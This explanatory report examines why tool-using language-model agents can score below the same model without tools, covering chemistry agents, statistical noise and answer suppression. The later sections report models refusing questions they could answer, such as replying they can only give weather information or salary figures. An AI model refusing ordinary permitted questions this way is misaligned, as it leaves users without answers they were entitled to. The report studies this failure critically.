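# Why language-model agents with tools can score below the same model without tools

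## What does it mean for an agent to score below its own base model?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use outside tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a chemistry database, before it answers. Tools provide what the model lacks, including current facts and exact arithmetic, and greatly raise its score on many tasks. On some sets of questions, though, an agent gets fewer answers right than the same model without tools. The drop is clearest on questions the model could already answer. This seems odd at first, since the model could ignore a tool it does not need.

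A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training sets the network's numerical weights, which come to hold a good deal of factual knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone. Models often do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering.

The model only writes text, so it uses a tool by writing a structured request called a tool call. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool call as a function's name and its arguments. Outside software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

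### One question, with and without tools

Many agents follow a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model writes a thought and then an action, and receives the tool's output as an observation. It repeats these steps until it gives an answer. In the paper's Wikipedia experiments, the model's possible actions were to search for a page, look up a phrase within a page, or finish with an answer. A search returned the page's first five sentences or, if no such page existed, five similar titles.

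A model without tools can answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" by simply writing "Canberra". With tools, it might first write that it needs to find Australia's capital, and then request a search for "Australia". The software returns the opening of the Wikipedia article. If those sentences name Canberra, the model writes a thought saying so and answers "Canberra". If they don't, it has to look further into the page, try another search or answer from memory. At best, the model ends with the answer it had at the start, but it may now write a malformed request, follow a page about something else, or run out of steps.

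An agent scores below its base model when it answers fewer questions correctly than the same language model, with the same weights, does on those questions without any tools. The run without tools is the no-tool control. In this report, "base model" means the model answering without tools, though elsewhere in machine learning it often means a model before instruction training. The prompts, loop, step limits and formats that turn the model into an agent are the agent's scaffold.

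Yao and colleagues ran such a control by deleting the actions and observations from the worked examples in the prompt, which left only the chain of thought. With Google's PaLM-540B model, the loop scored higher than chain of thought on Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia (60.9% to 56.3%), but lower on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages (27.4% to 29.4%).

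If an agent reasons in writing between tool calls, its base model should also be allowed to reason in writing. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of written reasoning. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) tested models without tools both with and without chain of thought in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. Chain of thought changed most scores by 4 to 8 percentage points, raising some and lowering others. A gap of that size between an agent and its base model could therefore appear or vanish depending on whether the base model used chain of thought.

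### Tools that add no information

Whether a tool adds information depends on both the model and the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool's utility on a question as the model's score when it has to use the tool minus its score without it. If scores run from 0 to 1, no tool can raise the score of a model that already scores 1 on a question.

For a model that knows Australia's capital, a tool can fail to add anything in three ways:

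- The tool is irrelevant. A currency converter has no bearing on capitals.
- The tool returns nothing. The search times out, or comes back empty.
- The tool returns what the model already knows. The search finds a page that names Canberra.

To study what happens when tools return no useful information, researchers can give an agent a no-op tool, which accepts calls but returns only a placeholder. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses one to separate how much the process of calling tools lowers an agent's score from how much the tools' results raise it.

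By contrast, a search that returns "Sydney" gives the model evidence against the right answer, and following that evidence may be reasonable if the tool is usually reliable. The error analysis in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) distinguishes these two situations. In some cases, a search returned a wrong identifier when the model had the correct one in memory. In others, the search returned nothing, and the model gave up a correct answer from memory and reported insufficient information.

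Fallback means answering as the base model would when the tools have nothing to add. An agent shows fallback failure when it scores below its base model because it does not do this, for example when it gives up a known answer because a search came back empty. The term is based on *ChemToolAgent*, in which Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) wrote that chemistry agents "cannot fall back" to the base model's abilities when tools offer no advantage.

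Tool overuse is a separate problem: calling a tool when the model could answer without it or when the tool cannot help. An agent that looks up Australia's capital and then answers "Canberra" has overused the search tool. The search uses extra time and money, but the agent still answers correctly.

### The argument that tools cannot hurt

The expectation that an agent should never do worse than its base model rests on an argument with three premises:

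1. The agent may decline the tool.
2. Having declined, it answers as it would have without tools.
3. It declines whenever the tool does not help.

If all three conditions hold, the agent matches its base model wherever the tool is useless and does better elsewhere, so its total score cannot be lower.

The freedom to decline the tool is the easiest of these to secure, because the scaffold's designer controls it. Wu and colleagues remove it in one setting by requiring the model to use the tool on every question. They compare this with a setting without the tool and another where the model decides whether to use it. The comparison separates how useful the tool is from how well the model chooses when to use it.

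A tool may affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't call it. The tool's name and description stay in the prompt, so the model is responding to a longer prompt than its base model saw. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking easy questions, such as the capital of Australia, while offering a related tool that could not answer them. Some models failed to give many answers they knew, even though they rarely called the tool. Answer suppression is a model's failure to give a known answer because a tool is present, whether or not it calls the tool.

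To decline tools at the right moments, an agent has to judge whether it needs help and whether a tool will provide it. Wu and colleagues point out that the first depends only on the model and the question, while the second also depends on how the tool behaves. A model could be right that it is unsure and still have no good idea of what a search will return. The argument doesn't require the agent to decline beforehand, though. An agent that calls a useless tool and then disregards the result loses nothing, so that would work just as well.

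Part of the argument's appeal comes from a theorem in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks they are. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. In the proof, the reasoner picks the best act in light of each possible observation. Since it could also ignore the observation and do what it would have done anyway, its best policy cannot be worse than that.

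*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, which goes on to dispute the theorem in some unusual cases, gives an example of this, to which numbers are added here. A bettor can stake $1 at even odds on a horse, or stay out, and thinks the horse is as likely to win as to lose. Both choices are worth $0 on average. A tipster offers a free forecast, which is favourable half the time. The bettor thinks the horse has a 70% chance after a favourable forecast and a 30% chance after an unfavourable one. Betting only after a favourable forecast earns 40 cents on average in those cases and nothing in the rest, so listening is worth 20 cents on average. If the forecast carries no information, the chance stays at 50% either way and listening is worth exactly $0. A useless tip therefore leaves the ideal bettor no worse off, and fallback requires the same of an agent.

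The theorem holds even though some tips mislead, because the bettor has already allowed for how reliable the tipster is. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to reasoners who update on uncertain information. An unreliable tool therefore does not make an ideal reasoner worse off on average, as long as the reasoner weighs the tool's output correctly.

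A language model may not meet several of the assumptions that Ahmed and Salow set out. Gathering evidence must have no drawbacks of its own, but a tool call uses up steps and adds text that the model must then read past. The reasoner must revise its beliefs by conditionalisation, the probability rule for taking in new evidence. Nothing guarantees that a language model does this, or that irrelevant text leaves its chances of writing "Canberra" unchanged. The reasoner must also choose whatever maximises expected utility and know in advance that it will handle the evidence properly, and a model may do neither. The assumption that looking does not alter what is true causes no trouble for factual questions. Ahmed and Salow also cite work by Geanakoplos from 1989 on how the theorem fails for reasoners who process evidence badly, for example by taking a signal at face value or by forgetting. An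 agent makes similar mistakes when it trusts every search result or drops an answer it had already reached.

### Kept, gained and lost answers

Comparing an agent with its control question by question gives more than two totals. Kept answers are right both without and with tools, gained answers are right only with tools, and lost answers are right only without them. The totals then obey an identity:

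score with tools = score without tools + gained − lost

In the water-chemistry benchmark of Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 78 of the 200 questions correctly without tools. With a chemistry simulator, it got 46 of those 78 right and 32 wrong, but it also correctly answered 62 questions it had previously missed, for a total of 108. Retention, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct with tools, was 46/78, or 59%. The model gained more correct answers than it lost because the simulator computes things that the model cannot work out unaided.

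When a tool has nothing to add, few new correct answers offset the ones the agent loses. If the base model gets 98 of 100 easy questions right, the agent can gain at most two answers but can lose 98. Even a modest rate of loss then lowers the score by almost the full number of answers lost.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this accounting. It studies models that can crop and zoom into an image, and divides both gains and losses by whether the model called the tool. The two kinds of loss correspond to the premises above. An answer lost without a call counts against the assumption that a declined tool has no effect. An answer lost after a call means that the model should have declined the tool or could not set the result aside. The split does not by itself prove that the tool caused a particular loss, because some answers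 would have changed anyway.

### How many answers change when nothing has changed

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability 0.8, and someone runs it twice without changing anything. The chance that it gets a given question right the first time and wrong the second is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. On average, 16 answers will look "lost" and another 16 "gained". Retention will be about 80%, even though no tool was added.

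The two flows cancel on average, so the difference between totals is more reliable than the number of lost answers, but it is still noisy. In this example, the difference between two runs of the same setup has a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, so a 5-point gap between one run of each kind would be weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging over repeated runs greatly reduces this noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a question-by-question comparison of two typical models can detect a difference of about 8 points from single runs, and of 2 to 4 points after averaging.

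How much noise to expect depends on the questions. If a model scores 80 out of 100, chance alone would turn at most 16 of its correct answers into wrong ones on a second run, on average. It would turn none if the model always got the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong. Near the top of the scale, chance losses are small in any case. The models tested by Paturi and colleagues answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without tools, and at that level chance alone removes fewer than two correct answers per hundred questions. Their study ran each question only once per condition, which would be a serious weakness with harder questions but matters much less with these.

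GPT-5.1's 32 lost answers are weaker evidence that the simulator did harm. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues ran the same agent four times with the simulator, and it answered 59% of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Their counts imply that between any two of these identical runs, an average of about 32 answers change from right to wrong and about 32 from wrong to right. The comparison is rough, since the model's answers may vary less without tools than with them. But a count of 32 from single runs is no evidence that the simulator made the model miss 32 questions it knew how to answer. Some of the 78 original successes were probably lucky guesses too, since each question had four options.

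Noise also differs between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of 4,116 model-question pairs and found that 221 results (5.37%) flipped. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. Even with randomness turned off, a single run can show false losses and miss real ones. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, once with a single run that always took the most likely next word and once with ten random samples per question. Of 329 questions that the single run marked as changed, 83 showed no reliable change in the repeated samples. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

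The remedy is a noise baseline, a repeat of the no-tool control to show how many answers change by themselves. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how a prompt's presentation affects answers, repeats the original prompt and counts only the changes beyond those in the repeat. Another approach is to require a consistent difference before blaming a tool. *$R^2$* (2026), which studies image tools, runs each question five times with tools and five times without. It labels the tool harmful only if the model is right at least four times without tools and at most twice with them, and calls a tool in at least three of the five runs that allow it. For a question with a steady 0.8 chance of success, the first two conditions alone cut the false-alarm rate from 16% to about 4%.

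### Picking questions by their no-tool score

Studies of fallback concentrate on questions that the base model can answer, and how they select those questions can exaggerate the losses. In the example with 100 questions, suppose a researcher keeps only the 80 that the model got right in the first run. The model's score on those 80 is 100% in that run, but only about 80% in a second run, also without tools. If the second run had included a tool, the researcher would have blamed the tool for the 20-point drop.

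Statisticians call this regression to the mean. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), an article in an epidemiology journal, the effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when researchers follow up only a group selected by its first measurement. Both conditions hold here. Cacioli found a similar pattern when comparing the two Llama versions. Among 187 questions on which the older version had scored at least 80%, 105 reliably got worse and none improved. Among 454 on which it had scored 20% or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Selecting questions by their first score therefore makes tools look harmful on easy questions and helpful on hard ones.

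Zeng and colleagues called a mathematics question simple if the model got it right in at least half of eight runs without tools. They then used the average of those same eight runs as the no-tool score to compare with the score with tools. Using the same runs for both purposes inflates the no-tool score, though averaging over eight runs limits the inflation. A question with a true success rate of 50% that passes the test will show an average of about 61%, and will tend to fall by 11 points on a rerun. A question that the model nearly always gets right will hardly change. In a further analysis, they sorted questions by 1,024 runs without tools, which measures each question's success rate so precisely that almost no inflation remains. Sorting the questions with one set of no-tool runs and taking the no-tool score from a fresh set also avoids the inflation, and needs fewer runs.

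## How was the failure found in chemistry agents, and how large was it?

The small shortfall on HotpotQA in 2022 came from one model and one kind of loop. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison in 342 experiments, with four language models, four sets of questions and five methods of connecting a model to a tool. The tool was Google Search for factual questions and a calculator for numerical ones. The models learned how to call it from three, five or seven worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting).

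Jacovi and colleagues thought that the no-tool controls in earlier papers were too weak. In a common control, the model was given the prompt written for tool use and made up the tool's output, which may not be the best way for a model to work unaided. They tested both this kind of control and ordinary chain of thought. A method without tools did best in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, although they published no scores for one of those ten. All four models did best without tools on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require reasoning about facts. GPT-3 averaged 75.0% there with its best no-tool prompt and 72.2% with its best tool method.

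Many of the gaps were this small, and each experiment ran only once, so the study is better evidence that tools brought little benefit than that they did harm. The models used the tools in more than 70% of cases, so the result was not simply due to models ignoring them. When a tool call failed, the software had the model write the missing output itself so that it could continue. In a sample of 50 errors, bad inputs to the tool caused about 60% of the errors with search and 80% of those with the calculator. In a later article, *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*, Jacovi (2024) suggested that training models to use tools was more promising than showing them examples.

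### ChemCrow

Chemistry seemed well suited to tools because language models often failed at tasks that ordinary chemistry software does exactly, such as turning a compound's name into its structure. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChemCrow, an agent that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a ReAct-style loop with 18 tools, including literature search, reaction prediction and a link to a robotic laboratory.

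Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks. They saw the answers in random order, with ChemCrow's rewritten to hide its usual format. They strongly preferred ChemCrow overall. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4.

GPT-4 alone did better than ChemCrow only on some of the easier tasks, such as planning how to make the insect repellent DEET or the painkiller paracetamol, which it could answer almost entirely from memory. Bran and colleagues had already noted this in the first version of their paper, in April 2023, but considered unfamiliar compounds the more useful test. ChemCrow ran on GPT-4, so in principle it could have given the same memorised answers. However, its designers wanted to demonstrate what tools could do, so they had instructed it to favour tools over its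 own knowledge, which kept it from answering from memory when it obeyed.

The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes another early sign of the failure. Bran and colleagues ran ChemCrow five times on a task about two catalysts. Its tools returned the correct reaction products every time, but in two of the runs the model misread the structure of one product and drew the wrong conclusion about how the reactions differed.

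### The ChemToolAgent study

Fourteen tasks were too few to show how often tools made answers worse. Yu and colleagues built a larger agent modeled on ChemCrow and tested it on 1,086 questions. They named it ChemToolAgent, although the conference version of their paper, *Tooling or Not Tooling?* (2025), calls it ChemAgent. It had 29 tools, including 16 new ones and 6 improved versions of ChemCrow's. The tools included a Python interpreter, web search, a reader for the PubChem compound database, and neural networks that predict toxicity or the products of a reaction.

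The agent followed the ReAct loop and ran on either GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models of 2024. Both models also reasoned step by step in the no-tool controls.

The first 700 questions covered 14 specialised tasks, with 50 questions each. Many use SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. Tools helped a great deal here, and both models improved on all 14 tasks. With tools, GPT-4o's score for converting a structure to its systematic name rose from 0% to 70%, and for converting a name to a structure, from 0% to 64%. Its score for predicting the product of a reaction rose from 12% to 78%, and for working out which ingredients would make a given product, from 0% to 42%.

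The other 386 questions resembled chemistry exam questions. MMLU-Chemistry has 70 multiple-choice questions at high-school and college level, GPQA-Chemistry has 93 at graduate level, and SciBench-Chemistry has 223 college problems that mostly require calculation. Yu and colleagues ran each question three times and averaged the scores. They also tested the original ChemCrow with the same two models.

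| Questions | Model | No tools | ChemCrow | ChemToolAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Chemistry | GPT-4o | 80.5% | 43.3% | 71.0% |
| MMLU-Chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7% | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| GPQA-Chemistry | GPT-4o | 40.5% | 27.5% | 33.8% |
| GPQA-Chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.3% | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| SciBench-Chemistry | GPT-4o | 60.7% | 52.5% | 60.1% |
| SciBench-Chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 56.1% | 65.9% |

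ChemCrow scored below its base model in all six comparisons. ChemToolAgent scored below it in five, though by only 0.6 points in one of them. In the sixth, with Claude on SciBench, tools raised ChemToolAgent's score by 5.2 points, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the agent's frequent use of Python for calculations.

The agents did worse than the model alone where they had no tool suited to the question, whether or not the question came from an exam. ChemCrow lacked good tools for predicting the properties of molecules, and on several of these specialised tasks it scored below a model with no tools. When the question was whether a compound had a certain kind of side effect, Claude scored 62% alone, 32% as ChemCrow, and 68% with ChemToolAgent, which had a dedicated predictor.

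### A tool that was the base model itself

ChemToolAgent's exam scores are especially surprising because one of its 29 tools, AiExpert, was the same general-purpose language model that ran the agent. An agent running on GPT-4o could therefore put a question to GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues included AiExpert for questions that the other tools could not handle. The agent could thus obtain its base model's answer either by replying without calling any tool or by passing the question to AiExpert and repeating the reply.

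Neither route guarantees the base model's score. The agent has to choose one of them, and a question about masses or atomic properties seems to call for Python or web search instead. The agent also writes the question that AiExpert receives. Yu and colleagues published a case in which the agent was asked whether a compound had known side effects on the liver and bile system. The agent typed the label "SMILES:" before the structure, and the side-effect predictor rejected the input as invalid. A second tool failed for the same reason.

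The agent then used AiExpert, which gave it access to the base model, but asked only about a compound with two loosely described chemical features and left out the structure. AiExpert returned a long, cautious answer about possible toxicity, and the agent answered yes, when the correct answer was no. Because the agent had changed the question, AiExpert's reply was not what the base model would have answered to the original.

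### What went wrong in the agent's answers

A chemistry expert examined the GPT-4o agent's failures on the specialised tasks and on MMLU-Chemistry and sorted the errors into three groups. Tool errors are wrong or conflicting outputs from the tools. Grounding errors are faulty tool calls, such as the misplaced "SMILES:" label. Reasoning errors are mistakes in the model's thinking, including wrong chemistry, bad algebra and overlooked information.

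On the specialised tasks, over 99% of the 102 errors were tool errors. The agent nearly always picked the right tool and used it properly, but many of the tools rely on neural networks that are imperfect. On MMLU-Chemistry, over 90% of the 64 errors were reasoning errors, which Yu and colleagues describe as subtle mistakes at intermediate steps in an otherwise sound approach.

One question asks what will remain in measurable amounts, meaning more than 0.10 mg, after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. The agent used Python to convert the masses into moles, the unit in which chemists count atoms and molecules. The results were correct: 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.00626 moles of bromine. The reaction is

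2 Rb + Br₂ → 2 RbBr

so each mole of bromine uses up two moles of rubidium. To react completely, 0.0117 moles of rubidium need 0.00585 moles of bromine. There are 0.00626 moles, so the rubidium runs out first and about 0.0004 moles of bromine are left over. That is roughly 65 mg, far above the 0.10 mg threshold. The correct answer is rubidium bromide and bromine.

The agent calculated the 0.00585 figure and wrote that it was less than the amount of bromine provided. It then concluded the opposite, that bromine would run out first, and answered rubidium bromide and rubidium. It also never checked the leftover amount against the threshold. Python ran everything the agent requested, and the mistake came in the text the model wrote afterwards.

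In another case, Python did the arithmetic correctly, but the agent had given it the wrong number. The question was about carbon-13 signals on a 600 MHz spectrometer. Carbon-13 resonates at about a quarter of that frequency, but the agent overlooked this and had Python multiply by 600, so its answer was about four times too large. In a third case, the agent called no tool. It wrote that tetrahedral complexes, a class of molecules, can show a certain kind of mirror-image symmetry, and then chose the option stating that they never do.

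These cases show how the agent failed, but they don't explain why it failed more often than its base model, because the expert classified only the agent's errors. GPT-4o without tools also misses questions, and nearly all of its errors would count as reasoning errors too, because it cannot make a faulty tool call or receive a bad tool output. A high share of reasoning errors is therefore to be expected on an exam, with or without tools. Yu and colleagues write that the agent appears more prone to delicate mistakes than a model without tools, but establishing this would require classifying the base model's errors in the same way.

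Three runs of 70 questions make 210 answers. The agent scored 71.0%, so it got about 61 wrong, while GPT-4o without tools scored 80.5% and got about 41 wrong. Up to two-thirds of the agent's wrong answers could therefore have come on questions that GPT-4o also gets wrong without tools. The rubidium question may be one of these, since Yu and colleagues do not show GPT-4o's answer to it without tools.

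In their HotpotQA experiments, Yao and colleagues had classified 50 wrong answers from the ReAct loop and 50 from chain of thought. Reasoning errors made up 47% of the loop's failures and 16% of those from chain of thought. Another 23% of the loop's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with the loop. They attributed the loop's extra reasoning errors to its rigid sequence of thought, action and observation, and found that the model often got stuck repeating earlier steps.

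Yu and colleagues offer two hypotheses about their own agent. The first is that it may lose track of the main problem because it must understand the question, choose tools, write calls and interpret results, all within a longer and more complicated text. The second is that tool outputs confuse the model when they are wrong or conflict with what it knows. In one case, a web search returned silicon as the element with the lowest electron affinity among four options, and the agent accepted this although the correct answer was calcium.

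Tool errors were rare on MMLU-Chemistry, so the error counts on that benchmark favour the first hypothesis. But unlike later experiments with no-op tools, the study did not vary the agent's workload while keeping the information from its tools fixed.

### How certain the losses are

The exam sets have only 70 and 93 questions, so scores on them are imprecise. A score of 80.5% on 70 questions and a score of 40.5% on 93 questions each have a standard error of about 5 points, which is roughly how far the score would typically move with a different sample of similar questions. If the two scores being compared were independent, GPT-4o's 9.5-point drop on MMLU-Chemistry would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a drop of that size could easily be chance.

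The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the agent and its base model answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Calculating it would require results for each question rather than totals. ChemToolAgent's four drops on MMLU-Chemistry and GPQA-Chemistry, all between 6 and 10 points, are also more convincing together than any one alone, but they are not independent, because both models answered the same two sets of questions. The 5.2-point gain for Claude on SciBench is similarly uncertain, with a standard error of up to 4.6 points.

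ChemCrow is the clearest evidence that the failure is real. With GPT-4o, it scored 37.2 points below the base model on MMLU-Chemistry, about five times the standard error even if the scores are treated as independent. Faulty software may explain part of the drop, since Yu and colleagues found that some of ChemCrow's tools no longer worked properly. The drop still counts as fallback failure, because an agent that could fall back would have answered from memory when its tools failed. But it is a poor estimate of how much an agent loses when its tools work.

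The choice of questions also enlarged the drops on MMLU-Chemistry. To save money, Yu and colleagues removed questions that all the models had answered correctly in preliminary runs. Tools had not lowered scores on those questions, so removing them reduced the total number of questions but left the number of lost answers about the same. The 9.5-point drop amounts to between six and seven questions out of 70. If, for example, 30 questions had been removed and the agent would have answered them all correctly again, the drop across all 100 would have been less than 7 points.

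The most important qualification comes from another test, in which Yu and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt. The agent's examples showed each step of solving a problem with tools, while the base model's showed ordinary written reasoning.

| MMLU-Chemistry | No tools | ChemToolAgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.3 |
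| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 76.7% | 70.0% | −6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 78.6% | 82.9% | +4.3 |

The examples barely changed the base models' scores, but they raised the agent's score by 4.7 points with GPT-4o and 12.9 points with Claude. Since the model's weights and the tools were the same in both tests, this suggests that much of the original loss came from how the agent used its tools. The Claude agent finished above its base model, with the highest score of any system on these questions, but its lead was only three questions out of 70, which is too small to show that tools help on exams.

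With GPT-4o, the remaining loss was confined to the college-level questions, where the agent scored 63.8% and the base model 72.4%. On the high-school questions, the agent scored slightly higher, 87.6% to 85.7%. Each level has only 35 questions, so this difference between levels is tentative. Worked examples do not always solve the problem either. Every agent that Jacovi and colleagues tested had at least three, and in most cases the agents still did no better than a model without tools, though the models tested were older and weaker.

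## Can a tool lower the score without being called?

ChemToolAgent had 29 tools and usually called some of them, so its losses could have come from writing calls, reading results or just having the tool descriptions in the prompt. In September 2026, Paturi and colleagues isolated the effect of the descriptions by pairing easy questions with one related tool that could not answer them.

### A related tool that cannot help

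The benchmark covers ten domains, including astronomy, weather, geography and currency. Each domain has one tool and 50 pairs of questions. In the integration domain, the tool evaluates definite integrals, which have numerical limits. One question in a pair needs the tool, such as the integral of x² from 0 to 2, which is 8/3. The other asks for the indefinite integral of x², which is x³/3 plus a constant. The tool returns only numbers, so it cannot produce this formula, and the model has to write it from memory.

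Paturi and colleagues wrote the second question in each pair to have a single checkable answer that a model could give from parametric knowledge. They ran six models under four conditions:

- the question that needs the tool, with the tool available
- the easy question without the tool, which is the no-tool control
- the easy question with the tool available
- the easy question with the tool available, later in a conversation where the model has already used the tool for the other question

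They did not tell the models to use the tool or to avoid it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each final response contained the correct answer. The results for the easy questions were:

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Trials in which it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
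| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% |

Flash-Lite lost 380 answers when the tool became available but called it in only 39 of its 500 trials, so at least 341 of those losses happened without a call. The same arithmetic gives at least 105 such losses for Flash and 41 for Pro. In one case, Flash-Lite correctly named an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

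An unneeded tool call does not always lead to a wrong answer. Grok called the tool in 80 trials and still answered all 500 questions correctly.

Even with only one run per condition, the losses are much too large to be chance, because the models were nearly always right without the tool. The choice of judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also unlikely to explain the losses. It belongs to the same family as three of the tested models, but bias in their favour would make their losses look smaller. It also marked more than 99% of their answers correct when they had no tool.

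The pooled figure of 63.5% depends heavily on which models Paturi and colleagues chose, because half of them come from one family. Giving each of the four developers equal weight would raise it to about 71%. Some questions appear more than once, and the 50 integration pairs contain only 43 different indefinite integrals. Each domain has a single tool, so a low score in geography, for example, could come from how that one tool was described.

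### Llama's losses came mostly from calls

Llama 3.3 70B lost 289 answers, but it went without calling the tool in only 120 trials. At least 169 of its losses therefore followed a call. Flash-Lite mostly declined to answer, whereas Llama tended to call a tool that could not answer the question. In the integration example, such a call can return a number at best, and the model must then ignore that number and write the formula itself.

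On the questions that needed a tool, Llama called the tool every time but gave a correct final answer in only 35.0% of trials, while the other five models scored between 78.8% and 98.6%. Llama therefore had trouble answering after a call even when the call was needed, so its low score on the easy questions is weaker evidence of answer suppression than Flash-Lite's.

The way developers present tools to Llama may encourage unneeded calls. Meta's prompt-format guide, *Llama 3.1*, has a template that instructs the model to respond with the function call that "best answers the given prompt". The template doesn't include the option of answering in words. Meta also warns that the 8B version cannot reliably hold a conversation while tool definitions are in the prompt, and recommends the 70B version (since succeeded by Llama 3.3 70B) or the 405B version for combining the two.

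If the test used this template, Llama made its calls partly because it was instructed to. Paturi and colleagues do not print their prompts in the paper, but they plan to release them with their code once the paper is accepted.

### What happens after an earlier tool call

In the fourth condition, the model had already used the tool for its proper purpose before the easy question. This could help by demonstrating what the tool is for, or hurt by making the model more likely to treat the conversation as being only about the tool.

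The six models lost 1,056 correct answers when the tool became available. After the earlier call, they recovered 410 of these but not the other 646, and they lost another 232 that they had still gotten right with the tool available.

| Model | Lost when the tool became available | Came back after an earlier call | Newly lost after an earlier call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 380 | 99 | 21 |
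| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 202 | 64 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | 74 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 289 | 165 | 31 |

The earlier call helped Llama and Flash-Lite. Llama's score rose from 38.0% to 65.2% as its rate of unneeded calls fell from 76% to 53%. Flash-Lite's score rose from 23.4% to 39.0%, although it called the tool about as rarely as before, so it improved mainly by answering more questions directly.

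Flash and Pro each lost slightly more answers than they recovered, but the differences are too small to support Paturi and colleagues' conclusion that an earlier call makes suppression worse for models that were less affected to begin with. Flash changed 145 answers between the two conditions, with 17 more losses than recoveries. If each change had been equally likely to be a loss or a recovery, a difference of about 12 would be typical. For Pro, the difference was 12, and about 13 would be typical.

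Even the large number of changed answers may be noise. With the tool available, Pro answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. If it had the same chance of success on every question, about 113 answers would change in each direction by chance, which is more than the 74 and 86 observed. A second run of the third condition would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

### Why a model might withhold an answer it knows

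Paturi and colleagues suggest that models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer. A model given a weather tool would then act as a weather service and decline other questions. Flash-Lite's reply about the anemometer fits this explanation well, although a question about a weather instrument is on topic for a weather service. A short instruction that tools do not limit what the model may answer recovered most of the lost answers. This also fits, but the same instruction told the models not to refuse, which would reduce refusals whatever their cause.

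It is uncertain how often the models refused to answer. The judge marked responses only as correct or incorrect, so the study did not count how many of the lost answers were refusals rather than wrong answers.

Differences between domains are weaker evidence. Paturi and colleagues observe that models lost the most answers where the tool's function was closest to the question. The median score across models was 37% for indefinite integration and 38% for geography, but 90% for political systems and 91% for measurement. However, they had no independent measure of closeness, and measurement seems to be a counterexample. A unit converter could directly answer one of its easy questions, which asks how many metres are in a kilometre. Models might therefore have got some answers in that domain by calling the tool, although the study was designed to rule this out.

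#### The wording of the prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question. If it described the model as an assistant for using a particular tool, the model could reasonably refuse other questions. This explanation can't be ruled out until the prompts are public, but complaints from developers suggest that Gemini models can refuse such questions even without such a prompt.

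In the Google developer forum thread *Need help understanding function calling mixed with prompts answered without functions*, Blackburn described a program that gave Gemini 2.0 Flash one function, for calculating an employee's monthly salary. The posted code contained no system prompt. When asked for a paragraph about San Francisco, the model replied that it could only calculate a monthly salary. After using the function once, it answered a general question about machine learning. In another conversation, it refused to define "entangle" until Blackburn told it to ignore the tools.

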